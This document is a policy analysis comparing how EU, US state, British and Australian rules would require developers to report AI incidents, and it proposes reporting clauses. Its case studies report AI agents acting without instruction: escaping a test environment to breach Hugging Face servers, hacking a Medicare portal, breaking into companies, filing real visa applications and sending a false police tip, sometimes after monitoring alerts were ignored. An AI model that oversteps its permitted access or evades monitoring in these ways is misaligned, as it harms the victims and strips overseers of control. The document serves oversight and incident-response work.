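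Anthropic spoke publicly sooner than some other developers. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal.

In October, Anthropic disclosed several less serious incidents, including the 20 visa applications mentioned earlier. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted applications there in May and August. The department said nobody had compromised its systems, and Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

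No existing rule clearly required that report. The applications caused none of the EU's four harms, and submitting a public form isn't a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense. The state laws would have excluded the case because it involved no injury, and nothing suggests the model was trying to deceive Anthropic. Still, the repetition matters, because if Anthropic had noticed the first applications in May and had to explain them to an authority, it might well have blocked the website before August.

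Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew what had happened, so even New York's 72-hour rule could have shortened only the last few days or weeks of the delay. A false tip about a crime could send officers to the wrong person's home, but no one was injured in this case and no reporting duty clearly applied.

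### The results side by side

The last column shows the time from the event to public disclosure where the dates allow it. California and New York share a column because they use the same definition.

| Event | Harm | Model released? | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California or New York? | Reported to an authority? | Time to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Intrusion on 41 servers; access to internal data and credentials | Main model no; Sol disputed | Probably, under the Code | No, according to California officials; the deception clause is arguable | Yes, to the AI Office | 9 or 10 days |
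| OpenAI models interact with RubyGems | No listed harm established | Unclear | Disputed | No | No formal report to the AI Office | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki | None measured | Not disclosed | Doubtful | No | Yes, to the AI Office, on an undisclosed date | About 3 months or more |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Unauthorised access | Not on the EU market at the time, according to Euronews | Only if the duty covers testing | No | Documents given to the AI Office voluntarily | Disclosed at the end of July |
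| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | None; the department processed none | In testing | No | No | Yes, to the US government, voluntarily | More than 4 months after the first |
| Anthropic model sends a false police tip | Police received false information | In testing | No | No | Police told in early October | More than 2 months |

None of the six cases clearly required a report under the state laws. Fischer and Presta reach the same conclusion about AI breakouts generally. In the EU, only the Hugging Face breach was probably reportable, but OpenAI also reported the wiki incident, where the case for a duty was much weaker. The AI Office's knowledge of incidents in 2026 therefore depended heavily on what companies chose to report.

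### The words that are missing

The EU and state rules have gaps for nearly opposite reasons. California's law applies to models in testing and internal use, but generally requires an injury before an incident must be reported. The EU's Code doesn't require an injury when there is a cybersecurity breach, but the AI Act may not apply to a model before its release. Two additions to the wording would close most of the gaps.

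#### "Whether or not anyone is harmed"

All six events fall outside the state laws' loss-of-control category because nobody died or was injured. Deleting that condition, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act does, would help but leave "loss of control" undefined. On June 27, OpenAI's staff saw an alert about the agents and decided to let them continue. The company could argue that it hadn't lost control then, because it could have stopped the evaluation and chose not to. Arnold and Llerena also warn against making reporting depend on terms as hard to establish as "loss of control" and "deception".

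A better trigger would describe what the model did. Paragraph 1(c) of the sample clause in the previous section covers an uninstructed action that crossed a limit or evaded monitoring. It would clearly cover the breach of Hugging Face, but it might not cover the visa applications, because Anthropic had told its model to use a practice form and might say that it had never set a limit on using live websites. A drafter could therefore add that a report is due when a model "gains access to, changes or submits anything to an outside system that its assigned task did not include". This would cover filing 20 forms but not loading the wrong web page.

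This wording shouldn't depend on what the model believed. In Google's case, the model guessed credentials that it thought were within the scope of the test, according to Soares, but the companies it reached were real.

#### "Whether or not the model is on the market"

If the AI Act included these words, the reporting duty would not depend on when OpenAI released Sol, or on whether an escape counts as placing a model on the market. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three break-ins, provided that the Act itself, and not just the Code, also counted cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. It still wouldn't cover the wiki, the visa applications or the police tip, which would need a trigger that doesn't require harm.

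The two additions would have made the biggest difference before the attack on Hugging Face. A model that reaches the internet from an environment without internet access has crossed a limit, and the sample clause's exception for tests wouldn't apply because the effects didn't stay inside the test environment. OpenAI would have had to report the escape within 72 hours of noticing it in late May. If the June 27 alert gave it reasonable grounds to believe that agents had crossed another limit, a second report would have been due by June 30, 11 days before the weekend of the attack. OpenAI would have had to explain to someone outside the company why the evaluation was still running, though officials might not have read the second report in time or understood its importance. In its own report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

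#### The cost of a wider trigger

Developers could fairly object that a government doesn't need urgent notice of 20 forms that nobody processed. Arnold and Llerena suggest a sensible compromise, with a wide trigger for short reports and narrower ones for demanding disclosures. They would also allow more time for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that developers can concentrate on containing them.

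For that breach, the first notice should have a short deadline. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it, and other companies had reason to check their own systems. A few lines naming the developer and the affected organisations would take little time to write, and the longer account could follow once the agents were under control. For the visa applications, a note to the State Department and an entry in the next quarterly summary would probably have been enough.

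#### Events that the developer doesn't notice

Developers can't report incidents they haven't found, however well the triggers are worded. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, outside researchers found the wiki, and Anthropic took about two months to notice the police tip. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts on the EU's Scientific Panel, which advises the Commission, have raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported. Uuk notes that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

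A drafter can reduce this problem by stating that the deadline also starts when a victim, a researcher or an official gives the developer credible evidence that its model was involved. Developers would then have less to gain from a slow internal inquiry. The rule wouldn't have helped on July 16, though, when Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but didn't know which developer to contact.

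## Copying the EU rules or asking for copies of EU reports

A country outside the EU can close these gaps by writing its own version of the EU's duties (mirroring), or it can require copies of the documents that developers already file with the AI Office (forwarding). Forwarding is quicker to enact and cheaper to comply with, but the country learns only what developers believe EU law requires them to report.

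### Britain's starting point

The British government was already developing a frontier AI bill in December 2024, when *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield et al., 2024) advised on how the bill should treat foreign companies. Two years later, the UK still has no such law. On November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, and makes recommendations on all ten.

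For now, the government relies on developers voluntarily letting AISI test models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called this access "really, really unique" and said that only the US shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In the same August interview, he said he would look at regulation if it seemed likely to help protect the public. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that developers will disclose incidents.

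After the Hugging Face breach, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan on September 4 to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ministers gave part of an answer on October 12, when they promised to examine how serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported through the regime set up by the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

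That bill is mainly about the organisations that attackers target. It covers providers of essential services and of certain digital and managed services, such as companies that run other organisations' IT. Howse (2026) explains in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government had already widened the test these providers must use to decide whether to report a cyber incident. The October announcement leaves open whether AI developers would also have to report.

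### Who has proposed what

Australia has moved furthest towards a national reporting duty like the EU's. In November 2026 its government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on developers that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The plan followed the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued for a domestic reporting regime in 2024.

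*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AISI and the AI Office could align their definitions of an incident, build a common registry, or tell each other about reports they receive. The information would pass between authorities, and developers would have no duty to send anything twice. The paper also suggests that each side separately monitor highly sensitive incidents, such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Theft of model weights would fall into that group, so the sharing might leave out some of the events that a foreign government most needs to hear about.

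Caputo and colleagues come closer to combining the two designs. They advise the UK to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, while keeping the power to act directly to prevent harm in an emergency. Their proposed law would cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. They acknowledge that no state can create a system of mutual assurances alone.

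California and New York have clauses on federal incident reporting that are useful models for a country that wants to rely on the EU. California's SB 53 lets the state's emergency services office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and failing to meet that standard breaks California law. The federal rule does not have to require a report to California, so the state might never see the reports. New York avoids this by requiring a copy of each federal report. Neither clause has much use yet because the US lacks a general federal reporting duty.

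Most countries have little existing law to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

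Schwab and colleagues also find that countries have mostly borrowed their reporting duties from older regimes. The duties therefore fall on whoever those regimes already covered, usually a business that uses AI rather than the company that trained the model. Britain could repeat this pattern if it simply added AI incidents to the reports that hospitals and utilities will have to file under the cyber bill.

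### How the designs compare

| | Mirroring | Forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of enactment | Slower: Parliament has to agree on definitions, deadlines, a form and penalties | Faster: a short clause can name the documents and the recipient |
| Cost to developers | Another form and set of deadlines for each country | Little more than sending a copy |
| Legal force | The country can penalise a developer for failing to report an incident | The country can penalise a developer for failing to send a copy, but not for failing to file with the EU |
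| Control over definitions | The country chooses its own | The EU's definitions apply, along with the disputes about them |
| Fit with local harms | The law can cover any event that affects the country | The country hears only of events that developers also report to the EU |
| If the EU weakens its rules | The national duty stays the same | The country receives fewer or less detailed reports |
| If a developer leaves the EU market | The national duty stays the same | The copies stop |

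#### Frameworks and incident reports

Forwarding works much better for frameworks than for incident reports. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is as dangerous in Britain as in the EU, so British officials need much the same information about it as the AI Office does. Copies would give Britain the fuller framework that OpenAI supplies to the AI Office, as well as the test results and samples of models' answers in the Model Reports. Britain wouldn't need to design its own filing system to obtain them.

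Views differ on how much other countries already gain from EU rules. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that AI companies can easily comply differently in each market. A developer can sell the same model everywhere, give European authorities full documentation and give everyone else the legal minimum. An opposing argument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that changing the model for each market would cost too much, so the Code becomes a worldwide standard for the companies that sign it. Both could be right, in which case safeguards built into a model would protect people in Britain, but British officials would still have no evidence of how well they work. Forwarding the EU reports would address that problem, because developers have already done the expensive work of producing them.

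Incident reports are harder to reuse across jurisdictions because an incident may affect people in only one country. For example, an AI agent might disable a system used only by British pharmacies. If the developer decided that its EU duty didn't cover the incident, it would file no EU report for Britain to copy.

#### Cost and security

If twenty countries copied the EU's reporting duty, each with slight changes, a developer whose model weights were stolen might have to file twenty initial reports in one week, with different questions and deadlines. Some of the engineers trying to contain the theft would have to help answer those questions. If the countries instead asked for copies of the EU report, the developer would write one report and send it to all twenty.

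Every authority that stores full copies of the EU reports gives spies and criminals another place to steal them from. A Model Report can describe which attacks got past a model's safeguards, and an early incident report may describe a weakness that the developer hasn't yet fixed. A country with weak security might do better to read the most sensitive parts on the developer's premises, or to receive them only when it has a specific reason to ask.

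#### Enforcement

A country that only asks for copies of EU reports depends on the developer's decision to file them, which it can't easily challenge. If a developer doesn't report a theft to the AI Office, the developer has no copy to send to London and so hasn't broken a British forwarding rule. Britain could follow California and treat a failure to meet the EU duty as a breach of British law, but a British court would then have to decide what the EU duty requires, including whether it covers models in testing. If Britain instead copied the EU rules into its own law, Parliament could briefly state whether they cover those models.

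Officials would also struggle to tell whether they had received everything on time, because the Commission might not reveal filing dates, as with OpenAI's report on the German wiki. A forwarding law could require a senior executive to certify that each copy is complete and to give the date of the EU filing, and it could penalize false statements.

#### Changes in the EU

The EU has already postponed its separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. Schwab and colleagues also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that enforcement of the AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. If a British statute required copies of whatever reports were currently required under EU law, a vote in the European Parliament could reduce what British officials receive without any vote in Westminster.

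A drafter could refer instead to the EU rules as they stood on a fixed date. That keeps the definition stable, but a developer won't keep filing reports with the EU after it stops requiring them. The national law therefore has to specify what the developer must send when no EU document exists.

Asking only for copies of EU reports would also leave out developers that leave the EU or never sell there. A company could keep a powerful model out of the EU to avoid the AI Act, release it in Britain, and escape both sets of duties. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. A country that relied on EU reports could miss developers whose models its own businesses use every day.

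### What Article 78 keeps confidential

Article 55 requires the AI Office to handle developers' reports according to Article 78, the AI Act's general confidentiality rule. As adopted in 2024, Article 78 binds the Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify products and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect the trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information they obtain, as well as investigations, legal proceedings and national security. The authorities may request only strictly necessary information, and must delete it when they no longer need it for the purpose they requested it for.

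This rule doesn't appear to stop a developer from giving its own report to another government. It covers information that people obtain while applying the Act, and a developer writes its own report rather than obtaining it. The business secrets in the report are also mostly the developer's own, which it can choose to disclose. A national law could therefore require developers to hand over their reports, and the government wouldn't need to ask the EU for them.

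A developer would have a better case for withholding some related material. Questions from the AI Office might reveal the direction of an investigation, and Article 78 protects investigations. An incident report might also contain a victim's confidential files or users' conversations, and contracts and data-protection law may restrict sharing them. A forwarding statute should therefore let a developer remove a passage only if another law requires the removal, and should make the developer identify the passage and the law.

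Officials could instead share reports directly. Article 78 allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries, where necessary, if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. AISI is not a regulator, so the British government might have to name another body as the partner or give AISI a new legal status. An agreement would also take time to negotiate, and the Commission would still decide what to share. Direct sharing would be more useful for checking the copies developers provide than as the only source of reports.

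Article 78 does not bind British officials who receive a copy from a developer. Britain would need its own confidentiality rules, including rules on what the public could obtain through freedom-of-information requests. Without them, developers would have good reason to write more cautious reports for the AI Office, because a copy might become public in Britain.

### The Medicare breach under both designs

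In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released:

- June 19: an internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
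- August 12: by this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- September 10: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- September 11: staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
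- September 15: the agency confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials.

#### If Australia had mirrored the EU

If Australia had copied only the AI Act, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, because the breach didn't clearly cause any of the Act's four harms. A law that also included the Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would have required OpenAI to report by August 17 at the latest, 24 days before it sent the email.

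Even then, OpenAI might have argued that the duty didn't cover an internal model, unless the drafter had expressly included models that are not on the market. A country that mirrors the EU rules can correct such defects instead of copying them.

#### If Australia had required copies

Forwarding EU reports to Australia would have worked only if OpenAI had reported the breach to the AI Office. It might not have, because the agent ran on a non-public model and the harm was in Australia. Even if the Act applies to escaped models that affect the EU market, an intrusion into an Australian statistics portal wouldn't obviously affect that market. But the Commission takes the broader view that duties begin in training, and on that view OpenAI might have had to report. Whether Australia was told about an attack on its own government would therefore have depended on how OpenAI interpreted disputed European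 law.

If OpenAI had filed within the Code's deadline, Australia would have received the copy by August 17, the same date as under a well-drafted mirrored law. If OpenAI had not filed, a requirement to forward EU reports would have made no difference.

#### What neither design would have changed

OpenAI apparently didn't document the breach until almost eight weeks after it happened. A deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened that period. The outcome might have been different if Services Australia had noticed the intrusion itself, but it began investigating only after it saw OpenAI's email. A law that required only the victim to report would therefore have produced no report before September.

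The way OpenAI reported the incident also caused delay. It described a "security vulnerability" and wrote to an inbox for such reports, so the agency's staff began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. The more unusual fact was that an AI model had broken in without anyone telling it to. PM&C found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its incident processes for malicious attacks, and that officials did not consider the wider implications early because they were unsure how novel the event was. Under either design, a mandatory form with a question about whether a model had acted without instructions, sent to a contact point with staff on duty, could have saved several days.

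### A hybrid for Britain

Britain could require copies of EU documents and add a short national duty to report events that affect the country directly. The clause below shows how this might work, with illustrative deadlines.

1. A developer that files a framework, Model Report or serious-incident report with the AI Office must send the British authority a complete copy on the same day, and do the same with every update.
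2. A developer must send the authority a short notice within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one of its frontier models, whether or not it is on the market:
   - (a) entered or changed a computer system in the UK without permission;
   - (b) contributed to death, serious injury or serious damage in the UK;
   - (c) gave substantial help to someone in the UK who appeared to be trying to make a biological weapon;
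   - (d) had its weights stolen, wherever the theft took place.
3. If the event creates an imminent danger to life, the deadline for the notice is 24 hours.
4. If a developer does not file a report with the AI Office within five days of becoming aware of an event in paragraph 2, it must tell the authority why. Within a further seven days, it must send the authority the information that an EU initial report would have contained.
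5. A developer that offers a frontier model in the UK but files no framework or Model Report with the AI Office must send the authority equivalent documents before release.
6. References to EU documents mean those required by the EU rules in force on a date set in this Act.

The table applies the clause to a hypothetical case. An American developer sells a model in Britain and the EU. While carrying out a research task, an agent running on that model breaks into the appointment system of a company that serves British hospitals. The developer finds out three weeks later, which the table counts as day 0. The EU dates follow the Code's schedule, as the Future of Life Institute sets it out.

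| Day | What the developer does | What the British authority has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Matches its logs to the intrusion | Nothing |
| 1 | Decides whether lost appointments could put patients' lives in danger | An urgent notice, if they could |
| 3 | Sends the ordinary national notice | The names of the developer and the affected company, a short account of what happened, and a contact |
| 5 | Files its initial report with the AI Office as a cybersecurity breach, or explains why it won't | A copy of the report, or the explanation |
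| 12 | Sends the same information directly, if it hasn't filed in the EU | The equivalent of the EU initial report in either case |
| 33 | Sends the AI Office its first four-weekly update | A copy |
| 47 | Fixes the cause and considers the incident resolved | Notice of the date, which it can question |
| 107 | Must have filed its final report | A copy, including the root cause analysis |

The notice on day 3 lets officials warn the hospitals before the developer has finished its fuller account. The copy on day 5 gives officials most of the details without a second form. If the developer concludes that EU law doesn't apply, Britain still gets the report, but a week later.

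Given the dates in the Medicare case, an Australian version of this clause would have required a notice by August 15. OpenAI's doubts about its EU duty could have delayed the fuller report until August 24, still 17 days before the email. The same weakness remains, because the period starts only when the developer has grounds to believe that something happened.

Paragraph 2(d) covers thefts anywhere because stolen weights can be used against any country. The other events must be connected to Britain, which keeps the number of notices down. If an agent breaks into a Brazilian bank, the British authority might still receive a copy of the EU report, but the developer wouldn't have to send it an urgent notice. Officials might want to add events abroad that show a new danger, but if many countries did the same, that would bring back the duplication that forwarding was supposed to avoid.

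A sceptic could fairly object that paragraphs 4 and 5 still mirror the EU rules. To enforce them, Britain would need its own list of required information, definition of a frontier model and penalties. For developers that stay out of the EU, it couldn't use the AI Office's list of models with systemic risk, although it could adopt the same computing threshold. The paragraphs would therefore save less legislative time than they first appear to. Developers would save more, because those that file fully with the EU would have to write only one extra short notice after an incident. They would also have a reason to file with the AI Office when the law was unclear, since they would have to give Britain the information anyway.

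Under paragraph 6, if the EU improved its reporting form, British law would still refer to the old one until ministers updated the date. To deal with a similar problem, California lets its emergency services office designate equivalent federal rules by regulation. The office must withdraw the designation if the rules stop being equivalent. Britain could give ministers the same power over EU rules, so that they could accept an improvement quickly and reject a weaker version.

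### Fitting the hybrid into British law

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be a quick way to introduce the cyber half of this duty, because Parliament is already considering it. The Cabinet Office says that the government will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". If "operators" means only hospitals, utilities and similar organisations, the new duty would have the weakness that the Medicare case exposed. A victim may not know that it has been attacked, or that the attacker was an AI agent, while the developer may have evidence of both in its logs.

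Victims such as hospitals would still need to report attacks, because theirs may be the only report if the attacker used an open-weight model. The bill could require reports from both victims and developers and have the authority match them, for example by comparing the times and network addresses in each.

The bill is poorly suited to biological incidents, because someone who uses a model to design a toxin might never affect the network of a hospital or a utility. If Parliament put the whole trigger into a cyber law, it would probably have to drop paragraph 2(c) or extend the bill well beyond its purpose. A separate frontier AI statute could cover both kinds of incident, but Parliament hasn't enacted the one the government was working on in 2024. Ministers could put the developers' cyber notice into the present bill and leave forwarding and biological incidents for a later one, as long as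 they don't treat the first law as sufficient.

Parliament is already examining this route. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs said they would assess the protections proposed for the cyber bill regime against evidence about companies' safety testing and incident reporting. In their November report, they also invited evidence on a global AI safety convention, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* mention Australia's work with other countries on common standards for reporting safety incidents. If governments agreed on one form, a developer could send the same report to each of them, and a country's access to information would no longer depend on whether an incident also counted under EU law.

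## What a cybersecurity incident report should capture

A form shared by several countries would have to distinguish three kinds of cyber incident. Outsiders may attack the developer, for example to steal its model weights. They may use the developer's model to attack somebody else. Or the model may attack an outside system without being told to. Who notices the incident first and who can stop it depend on the kind, so a form with one box for "cyber incident" would leave officials unsure whom to call.

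### Who sees the attack and who can act

| | Attack on the developer | Attack by people using the model | Attack by the model, uninstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Thieves copy the weights | A criminal has a model break into a retailer | An agent leaves a test and enters a real company's server |
| Likely to notice first | The developer's security staff or its cloud provider | The developer, if it monitors the account; otherwise the victim | The victim or the developer |
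| Able to stop it | The developer | The developer can close the account; the victim has to remove the intruder | The developer can switch off the agent; the victim can block it |
| Needs a warning | Cloud companies and other developers | The victim, other targets and other developers | Everyone whose systems the agent reached |
| Useful speed | Minutes to stop the copying, days to search for copies | Hours | Minutes to stop the agent, hours to warn victims |

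A report of stolen model weights will arrive too late to stop the theft. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Only the developer's own alarms work that fast. A report in the next few days is still useful because cloud companies can look for customers running the stolen model and rival developers can check their networks for the same intruders.

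When an attacker misuses a model through an ordinary account, the developer can close the account almost immediately. But the attacker may already have passwords to the victim's network and can continue with another company's model, so the victim needs to know too. If the model is open-weight, the developer may not see the misuse at all. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers' costs have fallen largely because hacking software is widely available and works with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers.

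In an uninstructed attack, the developer is running the attacking agent. NSA (2026) gives three examples: agents that bypass restrictions to reach unauthorised systems, move sensitive data out, or exploit flaws to gain access. The victim may not know whom to contact, as Hugging Face found in July. The developer can stop the agent and reconstruct what it did, so a call from the developer could save the victim days of work.

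Some incidents fit more than one category. Thieves might steal a model and later use it to attack a bank. An outsider might hide commands in a web page and hijack an agent that a developer is running for its own research. A form should therefore let the developer tick several boxes and state separately who gave the instructions: an authorised person, an outsider, nobody, or not yet known. The last option matters because engineers may need weeks to work out why an agent did something, and the victim can't wait that long.

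### What existing cyber rules collect

Governments already run reporting schemes for cyberattacks, and a reporting duty for AI developers should build on them where it can. The three most relevant are the EU's NIS2 directive, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) and Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadlines | Status in late 2026 |
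|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure | Early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that | In force through national laws, which were due by October 2024 |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations that the final rule covers | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not yet binding |
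| UK bill, as introduced in November 2025 | Essential services and certain digital and managed service providers | First notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 hours | Before Parliament; regulations from 2018 set a 72-hour deadline in the meantime |

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, missed its October 2025 statutory deadline to finish the CIRCIA rule. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft is not public, so companies can't yet tell how much CISA has changed what reports must contain or which organisations the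 rule covers.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the amendments British ministers promised in October would deal with loss of control as well as AI-powered attacks, and would ensure that serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told him that a mandatory scheme would depend on whom it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". She also argued that developers need to monitor their agents as they run, since companies have repeatedly reported breaches by agents months late.

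These schemes collect much useful information. Under NIS2, an organisation reports in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a severity assessment and any available indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a network address or malicious file that other organisations can search for. The final report covers the likely root cause. The US statute requires, where applicable, a description of the flaws the attacker exploited, the defences in place and the attacker's methods.

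But those are the victim's defences. A hospital can report that an intruder got past its firewall, but not which version of which model the intruder used, or that the model's developer had a filter that should have refused the request. Even a diligent victim usually sees only commands arriving at its servers. Developers in a covered sector may have to report attacks on their own systems under the same schemes, but none of the three was written for a company whose product was used in an attack on somebody else.

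CISA's new form, introduced on November 9, has the same limit. It distinguishes malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and describes the attacker's behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods. An organisation attacked by an escaped agent could tick "hacking techniques" and describe the methods accurately, but CISA would have no reason to think the case differed from an ordinary break-in.

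This gap makes it hard to measure AI-assisted attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive warned on November 3 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, but that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the surge in newly discovered ones. Three weeks later, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may describe different things, because the NCSC says the recent attacks use old weaknesses, or the evidence may have taken weeks to reach the agency.

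In its November statement, the NCSC said organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, software intended for security testers that lets a model plan and carry out a break-in. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Martin gives no count of attacks, with Artex or in total. To count them, officials would have to match victims' reports with developers' records, which developers mostly have no duty to hand over.

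However, another form would add to the reporting burden. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a US government tally of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents to federal agencies. Of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accept another agency's form. A drafter should therefore reuse wording from existing forms for dates, affected systems and hacking methods, and write new questions only for information that only the developer has.

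### The October 2026 guidance for developers

The closest thing to an American standard for developers is the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16. It is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that use such agents can apply it too. Its ten practices follow an incident from start to finish:

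- Before an incident, developers limit what agents can reach and prepare their staff.
- To detect one, they monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors themselves work and are secure.
- When something happens, they preserve and analyse evidence, and shut the activity down.
- They verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work.
- They coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

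Some of the advice would have applied directly to the incidents of 2026. The agencies recommend that developers give agents only the access a task needs, route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and limit communication between agents to intended channels. They tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which would help a victim that suspects a particular developer's agent.

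The guidance distinguishes control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company causes both, while an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. This would probably include an agent finding a way out of its test environment but not using it.

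Hoefer points out that developers following the guidance would keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and write after-action reports. A legal duty could simply require them to submit some of that work. But the guidance leaves severity scores for later, so two developers could still rate the same escape differently. There is also little in it about misuse, such as a criminal prompting a model through a paid account.

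### What the developer should add

Seven pieces of information would fill most of the gap between a victim's report and what officials need.

The report should name the model and its exact version, because a weakness in one version may be absent from the next. It should also record whether the developer had switched off any safeguards. If the developer gives only the brand name, other companies that build on the model can't tell whether they have the same problem.

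The access route is how the attacker reached the model: a consumer app, a programming interface, a cloud company, a stolen account, a reseller, or a copy of the weights. It determines who can cut the attacker off. If the attacker used an illegal reseller, banning one account may also expose the reseller's other customers. Banning accounts won't stop an attacker who is running a copy of the weights.

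A report should describe the AI's autonomy by listing which decisions a person made and which the AI made, rather than by giving a percentage. Officials need to know whether a person chose the targets, approved each break-in and decided what to steal. An attack that needs no approval can continue overnight and against many victims at once. These details also matter for the state laws' test of meaningful human oversight.

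The report should list all known targets, including those the attacker failed to breach and those that haven't noticed the attack. The developer may be the only one with the full list. Officials can use it to see whether an attacker is targeting hospitals in one region or picking companies at random, and to alert authorities in other countries. The developer should also explain how it knows that an attack succeeded. A model's claim that it broke in is weak evidence unless the victim confirms it.

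The developer should state which safeguards failed, which worked, and in what order. If monitoring failed, the developer should specify whether no alert appeared, nobody read the alert, or staff read it and let the agent continue, because each problem needs a different fix.

A record of warnings to victims should give the date, the method and whether anyone replied. A statement like "we notified the agency" can be true but not very useful, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach showed. If the developer hasn't warned a victim, perhaps because it can't identify the owner of a server, the authority may be able to warn them.

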